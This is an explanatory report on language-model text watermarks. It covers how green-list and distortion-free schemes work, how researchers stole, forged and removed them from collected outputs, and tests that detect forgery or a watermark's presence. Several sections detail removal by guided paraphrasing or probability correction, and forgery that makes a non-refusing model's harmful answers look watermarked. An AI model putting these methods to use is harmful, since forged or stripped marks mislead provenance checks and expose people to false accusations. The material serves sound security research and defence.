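# What a model's outputs reveal about its secret sampling rules

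## How a model's sampling can follow a secret rule, and what it means to expose it

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a separate, much simpler procedure called the sampling rule picks one. The company that runs the model controls this rule and can keep it secret. It may use the rule to plant a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that only someone with a secret number can check for. It may also fix the random seed, alter a decoding setting, or add a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal state and with it the probabilities. Outsiders usually see only the resulting text. Researchers in machine learning and cryptography have asked how much of the secret rule an outsider can learn from that text, how much text this requires, and when it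 can be proved that no feasible amount is enough.

The question matters in practice mainly because of watermarks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives this as the reason future Claude models will write watermarked text. By the end of July, the EU's code of practice on such marking had around 190 signatories, including several major model providers.

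### From probabilities to words

The pieces are tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines a language model as a deterministic algorithm that takes the prompt and the tokens so far and returns a probability for each token in the vocabulary, so the same input always gives the same probabilities. Only the next step is random, when the software draws one token according to those probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process until it draws a special token that ends the response.

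Providers and users can change the probabilities before the software draws a token. The usual control is temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. Two other settings discard unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry a watermark when any of these three settings differs from its default.

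To choose the next token, the sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that each token occupies a stretch as long as its probability. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. A provider can therefore introduce a secret rule by changing either the lengths of the stretches or the source of the number.

Changing the lengths changes the probabilities. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) gives one standard formula for the new probabilities, q(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(δ·g(v)), where p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, g(v) is a score that depends on the key, and δ sets the strength. In a green-list watermark, the score is 1 for "green" tokens, which are selected using the key, and 0 for the rest. If two tokens each have probability 0.5 and only one is green,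 δ = 2 raises the green token's probability to 0.88.

Changing the source of the number keeps the model's probabilities the same but replaces chance with a calculation. The calculation uses a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and produces outputs that look random to anyone without it. Under the standard definition, which Christ and colleagues use, no efficient test can tell such a function from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the function takes the key and the h preceding tokens, called the watermark context, and returns a score for every candidate token. Gumbel sampling uses those scores directly to pick the token. Tournament sampling, the method of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, falls between the two approaches because any one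 key shifts the probabilities, but the shifts average out over all keys.

### One key, ten identical words

Anthropic illustrates its watermark with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives each word a probability of one half. The provider feeds the key and the preceding words into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number between 0 and 1. If the number is one half or less, the next word is "overcast". Otherwise, it is "grey".

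Before the provider chooses a key, "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, because half of all possible keys lead to each word here. The rule is therefore distortion-free, which *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) defines to mean that the output's distribution, averaged over all the keys the provider might have drawn, is exactly the model's own. Once the provider has drawn a key, the choice is no longer random, because the same context always yields the same number and therefore the same word.

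Someone who collects ten continuations of this sentence will find the same word ten times. Under fair sampling, "overcast" and "grey" each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing ten times in a row, so the chance of ten matching picks is 1 in 512. That is decent evidence of a rule, provided that the observer has reason to think the two words are equally likely. A temperature near zero, or a model that gives "grey" a much higher probability, would produce the same ten picks without a key.

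Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, distinguish watermarks that preserve the model's distribution for a single token, for one whole response ("weakly" distortion-free), and for any number of responses together ("strongly" distortion-free). The example meets the weak condition but not the strong one. Averaged over keys, ten "overcast" in a row have a probability of 1/2, whereas independent draws would give 1/1,024. Wu and colleagues prove that no watermark can meet the strong condition once the same combination of key and context recurs, because a rule that met it would carry no signal. Such combinations eventually recur. Schemes that seed the number with the token's position, for instance, have no more distinct seeds per secret key than the longest response has tokens, typically between 10,000 and a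 million.

Designers can restore some variety. Kuditipudi and colleagues prepare a long list of n random numbers and start each response at a random point in it. For T responses of m tokens each, the distortion stays negligible as long as n is much larger than m·T². A thousand responses of 400 tokens would call for a list far longer than 400 million numbers, and the detector's running time grows with the length of the list. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) criticise a recent distortion-free scheme for the same two faults, limited diversity and slow detection. Gloaguen and colleagues show that if a designer constrains only the average over keys and otherwise maximises the strength of the signal, the best scheme always returns the same text for a fixed prompt. Tilting the probabilities within a limit that holds for every key keeps more variety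 but somewhat lowers quality.

Undetectability is a stronger requirement, and it applies to the one key actually in use. Christ and colleagues call a watermark undetectable if no efficient party without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, even after many queries, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Asking the same question ten times is one of the simplest such strategies, and it is enough to detect the two-word rule. Christ and colleagues believe that the scheme the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in 2022 is indistinguishable from the unmarked model only as long as no two outputs share a substring of a certain length. Their own scheme avoids this problem by beginning each response with true randomness and using that as the seed for the rest.

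Writers use "undetectable" loosely. Anthropic calls its pattern undetectable "to the reader", which covers people reading the text but not someone analyzing ten thousand responses with a statistics package. Wang and Shang's abstract explains undetectability as making a mark hard to detect and also hard to spoof. But spoofing, or forgery, is different from detection, because it means producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the marked model.

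### Four levels of exposure

"Exposing" a secret rule can mean anything from a well-founded suspicion to possession of the key.

| Level | What the outsider has | In the two-word example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Evidence that some rule is at work | Ten matching picks where fair sampling would vary |
| Parameters | The settings of the rule, such as h or the strength of a tilt | The finding that words further back than the fourth never affect the pick |
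| Working copy | An approximation good enough to predict or imitate the rule | A list of contexts, with the word that follows each |
| Key | The secret number itself | The pick in every context, including those that nobody has tried |

Cryptographers have ranked attacks in a similar way. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, separated a "total break", in which the attacker computes the secret, from "universal forgery", in which the attacker finds a signing method that does the same job without it. Knudsen (1999), in *Contemporary Block Ciphers*, extended the ranking to encryption and added a weaker attack at the bottom, the distinguishing algorithm, which can only tell the cipher from a random permutation. An attacker who achieves a stronger break can also achieve the weaker ones, but not necessarily the reverse.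 The distinction between computing the secret and doing the same job without it matters most here.

An attacker can sometimes do what a secret permits without recovering the secret. In the Ong–Schnorr–Shamir signature scheme from the 1980s, recovering the secret was provably as hard as factoring large numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues report that John Pollard nevertheless found an algorithm that could forge a signature for any given message without the secret. The proof was sound, but it covered only recovery of the secret, not forgery. *Attacks on Block Ciphers of Low Algebraic Degree* (Jakobsen and Knudsen, 2001) describes a similar attack on encryption. If a simple enough polynomial describes a cipher, an attacker can work out the polynomial from enough pairs of input and output, then use it to encrypt and decrypt without the key.

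Copying a watermark can be even simpler, because an attacker can record its picks in a table. Knudsen points out that any block cipher can be broken by storing all its inputs and outputs this way, but with 64-bit blocks the table needs 2^64 entries, so the attack is not a practical concern. It is more practical against a watermark with a short context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are only 100,000 possible contexts when h = 1, but 10^15 when h = 3. The pseudorandom function makes picks in unseen contexts unpredictable, but it does not protect picks that the outputs have already revealed.

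The copy doesn't have to be complete, either. Detectors typically add up a score over the whole text, so a forger whose table is right most of the time can write a passage that the detector attributes to the provider. Someone who wants to remove the mark can use the same table to avoid high-scoring words. Milis and colleagues list forgery from a large corpus of watermarked outputs among the known attacks. Such forgery leaves the provider's key secret, but a person can still be falsely accused on the detector's evidence. Another kind of forgery, "piggybacking", doesn't require exposing the rule. The forger changes a few words of a genuinely watermarked text to reverse its meaning.

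### How many outputs, and of what kind

Ten picks were enough in the example because the rule determined every pick. Most rules only make some picks more likely than others, so detecting them takes more samples. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + e. Over n tosses, this bias adds n·e heads on average, while a fair coin's count typically varies by about √n/2, its standard deviation. The number of extra heads grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation only as √n, so the bias becomes detectable when n is on the order of 1/e².

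If the cut-off is midway between the two expected counts and two standard deviations from each, the error rate is about 2 per cent in either direction. This requires n = 4/e² tosses, which is 400 for e = 0.1 and 40,000 for e = 0.01. No test can avoid this growth in proportion to 1/e², because for small e each toss raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by only about 2e² on average. In the green-list case with two equally likely words, a strength of δ = 2 gives e = 0.38 and requires fewer than thirty observations, whereas δ = 0.1 gives e = 0.025 and requires about 6,400.

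The same arithmetic applies to the keyholder. In one of the schemes of Kuditipudi and colleagues, the length of text that guarantees detection grows with the inverse square of the "watermark potential", which is 1 minus the average probability of the tokens in the text, so halving the potential quadruples the length. But the keyholder knows which way the rule shifts the probabilities in every context and can add up evidence across a whole page. An outsider who wants a working copy has to learn the shift context by context, with roughly 1/e² observations for each, so stealing the rule takes more data when contexts are long and the shifts are small.

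The kind of evidence an outsider has matters as much as the amount. Outsiders who see only the model's text have the least to work with, and even then it matters whether they can send their own prompts or only read outputs that others have published. Goldwasser and colleagues assumed an attacker who chooses each request based on earlier answers. They defended this assumption with the example of a notary public, who must sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. A public chatbot similarly answers more or less arbitrary prompts.

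Some interfaces also return token probabilities. If these already include a tilt, an observer can see it directly by comparing them with an untilted source, without needing thousands of draws. If the provider has only replaced the random numbers, the probabilities look normal, but the observer can still learn from them which picks ought to vary. An observer may also have access to a detector. Milis and colleagues grade detectors by what they return: a yes or no, a p-value for the text, or a score for each token. A p-value is nearly as revealing as token scores, because the change in p-value when one token is added or removed approximates that token's score.

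Finally, an outsider may have kept outputs from before the rule was introduced, which supply the baseline that the ten picks lacked. Anthropic is adding its watermark over a period of months to models launched before August 2, 2026, so a lot of unmarked text from those same models already exists.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

All this assumes that an outsider knows roughly how the rule works, which is a traditional assumption in cryptography. In January 1883, Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant the system's tables, dictionaries or machines, not the key, because too many people in an army handle this material for it to stay hidden. Claude Shannon put the principle as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*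 (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys and everything else should be treated as public knowledge.

Claude's watermark fits the pattern, at least in outline. Anthropic has said publicly that it uses a version of SynthID-Text, whose design was published in *Nature* in 2024, and keeps the key secret. A hidden temperature or steering vector does not fit, because it has no key apart from its settings. An outsider who learns those settings has everything needed to reproduce it.

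Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents be able to change the key at will, though he doubted that armies would manage it during a long campaign. Changing a watermark's key creates a different problem, because text written under the old key stays in circulation. The detector has to keep trying every key the provider has ever used, and each trial adds another chance of a false alarm. Wu and colleagues give the false-alarm rate for M keys as 1 − (1 − p₀)^M, where p₀ is the share of unmarked texts that one key wrongly flags. If each key wrongly flags one text in a thousand, a hundred keys raise the rate to about 9.5 per cent, and the provider can lower it only by requiring stronger evidence, which means longer texts.

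## Green-list watermarks learned from their own output

Most of what researchers know about stealing text watermarks comes from one design, the green list, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (January 2023). No other family of watermarks has faced as many published attempts at theft. The green list is easy to analyse, and because it shifts the model's probabilities, it leaks more than a scheme that leaves them unchanged on average. Milis and colleagues report that production systems use schemes that leave them unchanged on average, so the attack figures for green lists don't carry over directly to commercial chatbots.

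### How the mark gets in and how the detector finds it

Before each token, the software uses the key and the h preceding tokens to make a new split of the vocabulary. It puts a fixed share γ of the tokens on a green list and the rest on a red list, then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, equal to the logarithm of its probability up to a constant shared by all tokens. Adding δ therefore multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2.

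Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a stricter version that never picks a red token. This version spoils passages in which the next word is practically fixed. After "Barack", for instance, it may forbid "Obama". The softer tilt has little effect on such words. If a red token has a probability of 0.99 and green tokens share the remaining 0.01, δ = 2 lowers the red token's probability only to 0.93. The watermark is therefore strongest where the model has a real choice of words, and weak in memorised text or computer code.

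The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the split at every position, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would give. For G green tokens in a text of T tokens, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the expected count, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A text with 129 green tokens scores 29/7.1, or about 4.1. The usual cut-off is 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a small open model with δ = 2, its 200-token passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, which gives a z of 8.4. Of about 500 passages, 98.4 per cent cleared the cut-off.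 Those that fell short were mainly low-entropy texts.

### The leak, and the price of closing it

If one of two equally likely words is green and the other is red, a watermark with δ = 2 makes the green word appear about 88 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio between their frequencies is 2, which equals δ. If the words share a colour, each still appears half the time. Anyone who knows that the words would be equally likely without the watermark can therefore work out both their colours and δ from a single green-red pair.

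Kirchenbauer and colleagues themselves noted that an attacker could learn the rules without the key by tabulating which tokens follow each context. They relied on the large number of lists for protection, since each context has its own. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, filling in every entry of every list would take about 2.5 billion tokens if the context is one token long (h = 1) and 6 × 10^18 if it is three (h = 3).

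A longer context makes forgery harder but also makes the watermark easier to remove. Every token helps choose the lists for the h tokens after it, so if someone changes one word of a finished text, the detector rebuilds the wrong list at h later positions. With h = 5 and half the vocabulary green, one substitution adds 2.5 red tokens on average. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended an h of 2 or 3 for the simple rule.

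They also designed a rule to soften the trade-off. It looks back over several tokens but uses only one of them, together with the candidate token, to decide the candidate's colour. Changing one word then adds only about one red token, however far back the rule looks. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up led by Kirchenbauer, compared variations on the scheme. SelfHash, which performed best, looks back three tokens, and researchers regarded it as safe from forgery.

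### Thirty thousand answers for $42

That reputation lasted until *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024), the first full study of the threat. The attacker sends prompts to the watermarked model and reads the answers. In the main experiments, the attacker has no token probabilities, no access to a detector and no unwatermarked text from the same model. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker knows the scheme and all its parameters except the key. The attacker also has an ordinary open model, which first supplies a baseline and later writes the forgeries. The study assumes the attacker already knows that a watermark is present. Separate statistical tests can check for one, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes such a test in its audit of a production model.

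If a token follows a certain context much more often in the marked answers than in ordinary text, it is probably green there. But most contexts never appear in the data. Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens, or at most 24 million tokens, and there are more than a trillion possible three-token contexts. SelfHash uses only one of the preceding tokens to set the colour, so they could pool evidence from many different contexts that shared that token. Without pooling, the average success rate of their forgeries fell from around 80 per cent to below 50.

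An imperfect copy of the green lists is enough to forge the watermark because the detector counts green tokens across the whole text. The forged texts averaged about 450 tokens. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, unmarked text of that length contains about 113 green tokens. A detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 will classify the text as watermarked if it contains 141, or 31 per cent.

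Jovanović and colleagues worked on Llama models they had watermarked themselves. Collecting the answers would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and with SelfHash about 10,000 answers gave nearly the full effect. A forgery counted as a success only if GPT-4 judged the text good enough and a detector with the one-in-1,000 false positive rate accepted it. For removal, they had a paraphrasing model rewrite watermarked texts averaging more than 1,000 tokens while trying to avoid tokens that the copy rated as green. A rewrite counted only if it kept the meaning. The table gives their results for four rules, across two model sizes and two sets of prompts. "Sum" also looks back three tokens but uses all three to determine the green list.

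| Rule for the green list | Forgeries accepted | Removed by paraphrasing alone | Removed with the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed list (h = 0) | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| Previous token (h = 1) | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| SelfHash (h = 3, one token decides) | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| Sum (h = 3, all three decide) | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

Rules that are harder to forge are expected to be easier to remove. Sum fits this pattern, since it is the hardest rule to forge and plain paraphrasing usually removes it. The other three rules are easier to forge but resist an ordinary paraphraser. Even five rounds of paraphrasing removed SelfHash from at most 32 per cent of texts. But an attacker can use the same learned copy of the rule that allows forgery to tell the paraphraser which words to avoid, and most of the resistance disappears. A provider who accepts some risk of forgery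 in exchange for a durable mark may therefore get a mark that is also easy to remove.

The attackers had learned the watermark from answers to harmless, news-like prompts, but their copy also worked on subjects they had never asked about. The larger of the two watermarked models refused every request in a set of harmful questions, but the attackers' own model, which seldom refused, answered them in text that the detector attributed to the watermarked model. This worked 87 per cent of the time for SelfHash.

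The attacker ends up with a scoring function that estimates how likely each token is to be green after a given context, but does not recover the key. The estimates are poor for contexts that never appeared in the model's answers, whereas the key would give every list exactly. The exception is a watermark with a single fixed list. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) defines the secret key of that variant as the green list itself, so anyone who has learned the whole list has the key.

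### Doing without knowledge of the scheme

Jovanović and colleagues gave their attacker the scheme's parameters and the way it combines the preceding tokens. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *De-mark*, showed that an attacker needs neither. As in the two-word example, they have the marked model choose at random between two words, then take the logarithm of the ratio of the words' probabilities. If the model has no preference of its own, the result is δ or −δ for words of different colours and 0 for words of the same colour. Real models have preferences, partly for whichever word comes first in the request, so Chen and colleagues also swap the order and average the results. They prove that the estimate is right on average if the remaining errors are equally likely in either direction.

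An outsider can sort words into two colours by comparing many pairs after the same context. Shortening that context one token at a time until the colours change reveals h. The outsider then has both the rule's parameters and a working copy of the rule. In tests with h = 3 and δ = 2, the method coloured about 87 per cent of words correctly when the interface returned token probabilities. When the interface returned only text, and each probability was estimated from ten sampled answers, it coloured 86 per cent correctly. Its estimates of δ became unreliable when δ was small, as expected if the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the bias.

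Forgery worked with text alone. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the detector accepted 84 to 94 per cent of the forged texts and none of the same model's unmarked texts. Chen and colleagues also removed the watermark by correcting the tilted probabilities as the model writes, rather than rewriting finished text, so that new text comes out with almost no mark. Across three open models, this cut the share of texts detected from 82–95 per cent to 2–15 per cent and lowered an automatic quality rating by at most about one point in 100. The method also removed most of the signal from two distortion-free schemes that derive their choices from the preceding tokens. These schemes leave the probabilities unchanged on average over all keys, but that did not hide the one key in use.

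This kind of removal depends on token probabilities, which a provider can withhold. It also takes many queries, because each context has its own green list. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added their own watermark to ChatGPT's output by applying green lists to the token probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned. They then reduced the watermark's detection rate from 90 to 25 per cent. Because the watermark was their own, the result is not evidence about any secret rule of OpenAI's.

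A third group, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), tested whether a model could learn the pattern through training, without anyone measuring it first. For *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, they generated 640,000 marked passages of 256 tokens with Llama 2 and trained a second copy of the model on them. They judged the result by the median p-value, where a p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high as the text being tested.

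With a fixed list and δ = 2, the trained model's text had a p-value of 2 × 10^−15, close to the 6 × 10^−16 of the real watermark. With h = 1 the p-value was 8 × 10^−7, still far below any ordinary cut-off, but with h = 2 it was 0.1, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. More training data kept improving the results. In a variant that trains on token probabilities instead of text, five times as much training lowered the h = 2 figure from 0.1 to 0.012. Further training on ordinary text erases the learned pattern, which matters more to developers who want to build a watermark into an open model than to a forger.

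Against this family of watermarks, knowing the design helped more than having nearly seven times as much data. A model barely learned a rule with a two-token context from about 164 million tokens of text, while in the stealing study Jovanović and colleagues copied SelfHash, which looks back three tokens, from at most 24 million. They knew that only one of the preceding tokens mattered and could pool their evidence accordingly.

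Gu and colleagues also tried to forge a watermark by training a less cautious chat model on answers from a watermarked version of Llama 2's chat model, with h = 1. On a set of toxic questions, the imitation gave harmful answers 71 per cent of the time, while the watermarked model gave none. Those harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002, which is suspicious, but a detector with a cut-off of 0.001 would have missed at least half of them. The forgery was therefore much weaker than those of 2024. Gu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that watermarks should be used only to detect machine-written text, never to blame a particular model for it.

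### Traces in forged text

A provider can look for signs of the gaps in a forger's working copy of the rules. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), including all three researchers from the stealing study, reasoned that a forger can favour green tokens only in word sequences that appeared in the collected answers. Elsewhere, the forger's model chooses tokens without regard to colour, so the green tokens in a forged text should appear disproportionately in common phrases. The real watermark has no such gaps, because the key colours rare and common phrases alike.

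The provider doesn't know which answers the forger collected, so the test uses a large collection of web text as a substitute. For each token in a suspect text, it records the colour and how common the surrounding phrase is, then computes the correlation between them. Genuine text can show some correlation too, because common phrases are often predictable and a small tilt rarely changes a predictable word. To allow for this, the provider has its own model continue the first 25 tokens of the suspect text and checks whether the correlation in the continuation differs from the one in the suspect text by more than chance.

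Gloaguen and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of genuine texts. With 3,000 tokens, it caught at least 91 per cent of forgeries in every case, whether the forger had counted frequencies or trained a model. With 500 tokens, it caught between 16 and 62 per cent, so a single forgery of the usual 450 tokens would often go undetected. The provider can join several texts from one source into a longer sample, which makes the method better suited to detecting a campaign of forgeries than to clearing someone over one disputed message.

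The test covers only forgers who learn from collected outputs, not piggybacking, in which someone changes a few words of a genuine text. Gloaguen and colleagues do not guarantee the test's power, and they suspect that a forger who learned the lists adaptively, rather than from a fixed collection, might not leave the same traces.

### A different key for each answer

Another defence is to hold several keys and choose one at random for each answer, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested in the original green-list paper. They argued that if every word is green under half of the keys, word frequencies averaged over many answers show no bias. Jovanović and colleagues still forged text when the provider used several keys. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) therefore also changes the detector, so that it accepts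 a text as genuine only if it finds exactly one key. A forger who learns from a mixture of answers copies a mixture of keys, so the detector tends to find either several keys or none in the forged text.

With a single key, Aremu and colleagues' strongest forger succeeded at most 9 per cent of the time after collecting 100 answers and 79 per cent after 10,000. With four keys, the success rate of frequency-based forgery fell from 64–87 per cent to 15–26 per cent, depending on the watermark and the test questions. The success rate of forgery by training on outputs fell from around 80 per cent to 1–6 per cent. More than half of the improvement comes from a stricter acceptance rule, which requires a text to match exactly one key. In one experiment with SelfHash, four random keys reduced success from 75 to 51 per cent when the detector accepted a match with any key, and to 21 per cent under the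 stricter rule.

Aremu and colleagues also prove a limit on the forger's success that doesn't depend on how many answers the forger has collected. Suppose that a forged text triggers each of r keys independently with the same probability p. It triggers exactly one with probability

r · p · (1 − p)^(r−1)

If p is low, the text usually triggers no keys, and if p is high, it usually triggers too many. The forger's best choice is p = 1/r, which succeeds with probability (1 − 1/r)^(r−1), or 0.42 for four keys. This guarantee is weak, and adding keys lowers the limit only slowly, and never below 1/e, about 0.37. The much lower rates in the experiments come from how current forgers behave, and a forger who aimed better might succeed more often within the same limit.

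The proof also assumes that the forger can't sort the collected answers by key. To test this, Aremu and colleagues gave the forger some answers labelled with their keys. It learned to sort new ones with up to 92 per cent accuracy, and forgery success rose to 65 per cent. A real attacker would have no such labels, but a forger that grouped answers by statistical similarity, with 5,000 answers per key, still succeeded 62 per cent of the time against a fixed list and 45 per cent against SelfHash. The defence is therefore strongest where the individual lists are already hard to tell apart.

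Using several keys has a small downside for honest users. With four keys, the detector missed 3 per cent of genuine texts. Someone who pastes together parts of two genuine answers may also trigger two keys, so Aremu and colleagues recommend reviewing such cases rather than alleging forgery.

Neither defence makes removal harder. Aremu and colleagues found that when the improved paraphraser from the stealing study rewrote SelfHash texts, 90 per cent escaped detection with one key and 88 per cent with four. An attacker hardly needs to steal the watermark's rules to remove it from shorter texts. Milis and colleagues had a small open model paraphrase marked answers of about 360 tokens without any knowledge of the watermark, and the detector missed 90 per cent of those that carried a single-key green list.

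## Testing whether a service is watermarked at all

In the stealing study by Jovanović and colleagues, the attackers already knew that the model had a watermark. Someone using an ordinary chatbot must first find out whether it has one. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) tried to do this using only prompts and text replies, without token probabilities, control over temperature, a detector or an unmarked copy of the model. They wrote three statistical tests, one for each main family of watermark at the time. Each test looks for a regularity that the family's design makes hard to avoid.

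### Choices that depend only on the last few words

Only the last h tokens of the preceding text affect a green list, so the first test varies recent and earlier text separately. The model completes a short sentence with one of four words, and the testers change the sentence's opening and the string of digits just before the choice. Gloaguen and colleagues collected 100 replies for each of the 90 combinations of ten openings and nine digit strings.

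For each cell, the test calculates the log-odds of the most popular word, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the word's share of the replies. At a temperature of 1, the watermark raises this figure by about δ if the word is green and the competing words are red, and lowers it by about δ if the word is red and a competing word is green. An opening may also make a word more likely for ordinary reasons, but this affects the whole row, so the test compares each cell with its row's median.

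The test flags cells that lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from that median, then counts the high and low flags in each column. With a green list, one digit string may make the word unusually rare after all ten openings, while another never does. In an unmarked model, the flags should be scattered. The test statistic is the highest column count minus the lowest, with a maximum of ten. Shuffling the grid 10,000 times shows how often chance would produce a difference at least as large.

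### A limited stock of replies

This grid does not work against the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which replaces only the random numbers. The scheme's replies to a given prompt vary only because it starts at a random position in its secret list. *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) points out that without this random start, a prompt would get the same reply every time. A list of N positions therefore allows at most N different replies to a given prompt.

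The expected number of different replies follows from a short calculation. One query misses a given starting position with probability 1 − 1/N, and n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^n. Adding up the positions that at least one query has hit gives

R(n) = N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)^n)

If the list has N = 256 positions, 256 queries yield about 162 different replies, whereas an unmarked model would give 256. The first repeat typically comes after about 20 replies. Gloaguen and colleagues used 1,000 replies of 50 tokens each. For that many replies, the formula predicts about 251 different texts if the list has 256 positions and 791 if it has 2,048.

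The comparison only works if an unmarked model would practically never give the same reply twice. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore used an open-ended story prompt, and found that repeats become exponentially rarer as replies get longer. Even at a temperature of 0.4, which makes repeats much more likely, replies of a little over 200 tokens would be long enough to eliminate them.

A provider could hide the repeats by using a longer list. With a million positions, 1,000 replies would contain half a repeat on average. But a longer list would slow the detector. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, measured 38 seconds per text for a list of 420 positions and 194 seconds for 2,048. At that rate, checking one text against a million positions would take about 26 hours.

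### Contexts that have come up before

The third family is designed to avoid the distortion from repeated contexts that Wu and colleagues analysed. These schemes keep a record, or cache, of the contexts they have already marked. When a context comes up again, they sample normally, without the key.

When a watermark skips contexts already in its cache, the model answers the same question differently depending on whether the context is new. To detect this, Gloaguen and colleagues had the model copy a random string and then choose between two words. After the first reply, the string was in the cache, so further replies showed the model's unwatermarked preference. They then cleared the cache before each query to measure the watermarked preference. They collected 75 replies in each condition and checked whether the proportions choosing each word differed by more than chance.

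The size of the difference depends on the scheme. In DiPmark, a strength setting of 0.3 turns an even choice into an 80–20 split. The δ-reweight scheme always picks the same word in a given context. Removing the cache doesn't hide these schemes, because their choices then depend on recent context every time. The green-list test detected all the cache-free versions on the three models tried.

The cache test requires a guess about how the provider manages its cache. For live services, Gloaguen and colleagues assumed a single cache, shared by all users and cleared every 1,000 seconds. If a provider kept the cache longer, both sets of replies could come from the model's normal distribution, and the test would not detect the watermark.

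### Accuracy, and what else the replies reveal

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without a watermark and with several variants from each watermark family. The fixed-list test detected its target in every run, with both list lengths. At a significance level of 5 per cent, the green-list test caught most variants in nearly every run, but it caught one of the weaker settings on Llama 2 13B in only 54 per cent of runs and missed two of the eight settings on Qwen2 7B every time. The cache test always caught δ-reweight, and it caught DiPmark in 56 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model and strength.

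At the 5 per cent significance level, the tests gave false alarms in 0 to 10 per cent of runs on unwatermarked models. At the 1 per cent level, they did so in at most 3 per cent. The tests also distinguished between watermark families, since the median p-value never fell below 0.05 when a test targeted the wrong family.

Once a test has found a watermark, the same replies can reveal some of its parameters. For green lists, Gloaguen and colleagues estimated δ divided by the temperature, so an outsider who doesn't know the temperature learns only the ratio. Finding h took another 5,000 queries, or 50,000 for SelfHash. They did not manage to estimate γ, the green share of the vocabulary. For fixed lists, fitting the curve R(n) gave lengths of 256 to 259 when the true length was 256, and 1,831 to 2,107 when it was 2,048. For cached schemes, they could always distinguish DiPmark from δ-reweight,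 but their estimates of DiPmark's strength became unreliable at high values. These estimates don't produce a working copy of the rule or reveal the key.

### Attempts to hide the rule

Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own tests. Switching the watermark off for every second query had little effect on the green-list and fixed-list tests, but the cache test narrowly failed to detect DiPmark at its highest strength. Switching the watermark off for random tokens worked better against the fixed-list test. If 5 per cent of tokens are unwatermarked, only about one 50-token reply in thirteen is watermarked throughout, so exact repeats become rare. The test then failed to detect a watermark with a list of 2,048 positions.

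Choosing among three keys at random did not hide green lists. A word that is green under two keys and red under the third still has an advantage on average, and that advantage depends on the context, as a single key's effect does. Liu and colleagues' defence, Water-Bag, removes the advantage by pairing every key with an inverse that exactly cancels its effect.

They tested the defence with their own presence test, Water-Probe, which is meant to work on all watermark families. It uses two questions that are worded differently but have similar answers. If the service is watermarked, changing the key should shift the answers to both questions in the same way. An outsider can't change the key, but can have the model write a few random words before answering. Replies that begin with the same words were probably generated with the same part of the key, so grouping replies by their opening words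 has a similar effect to changing the key.

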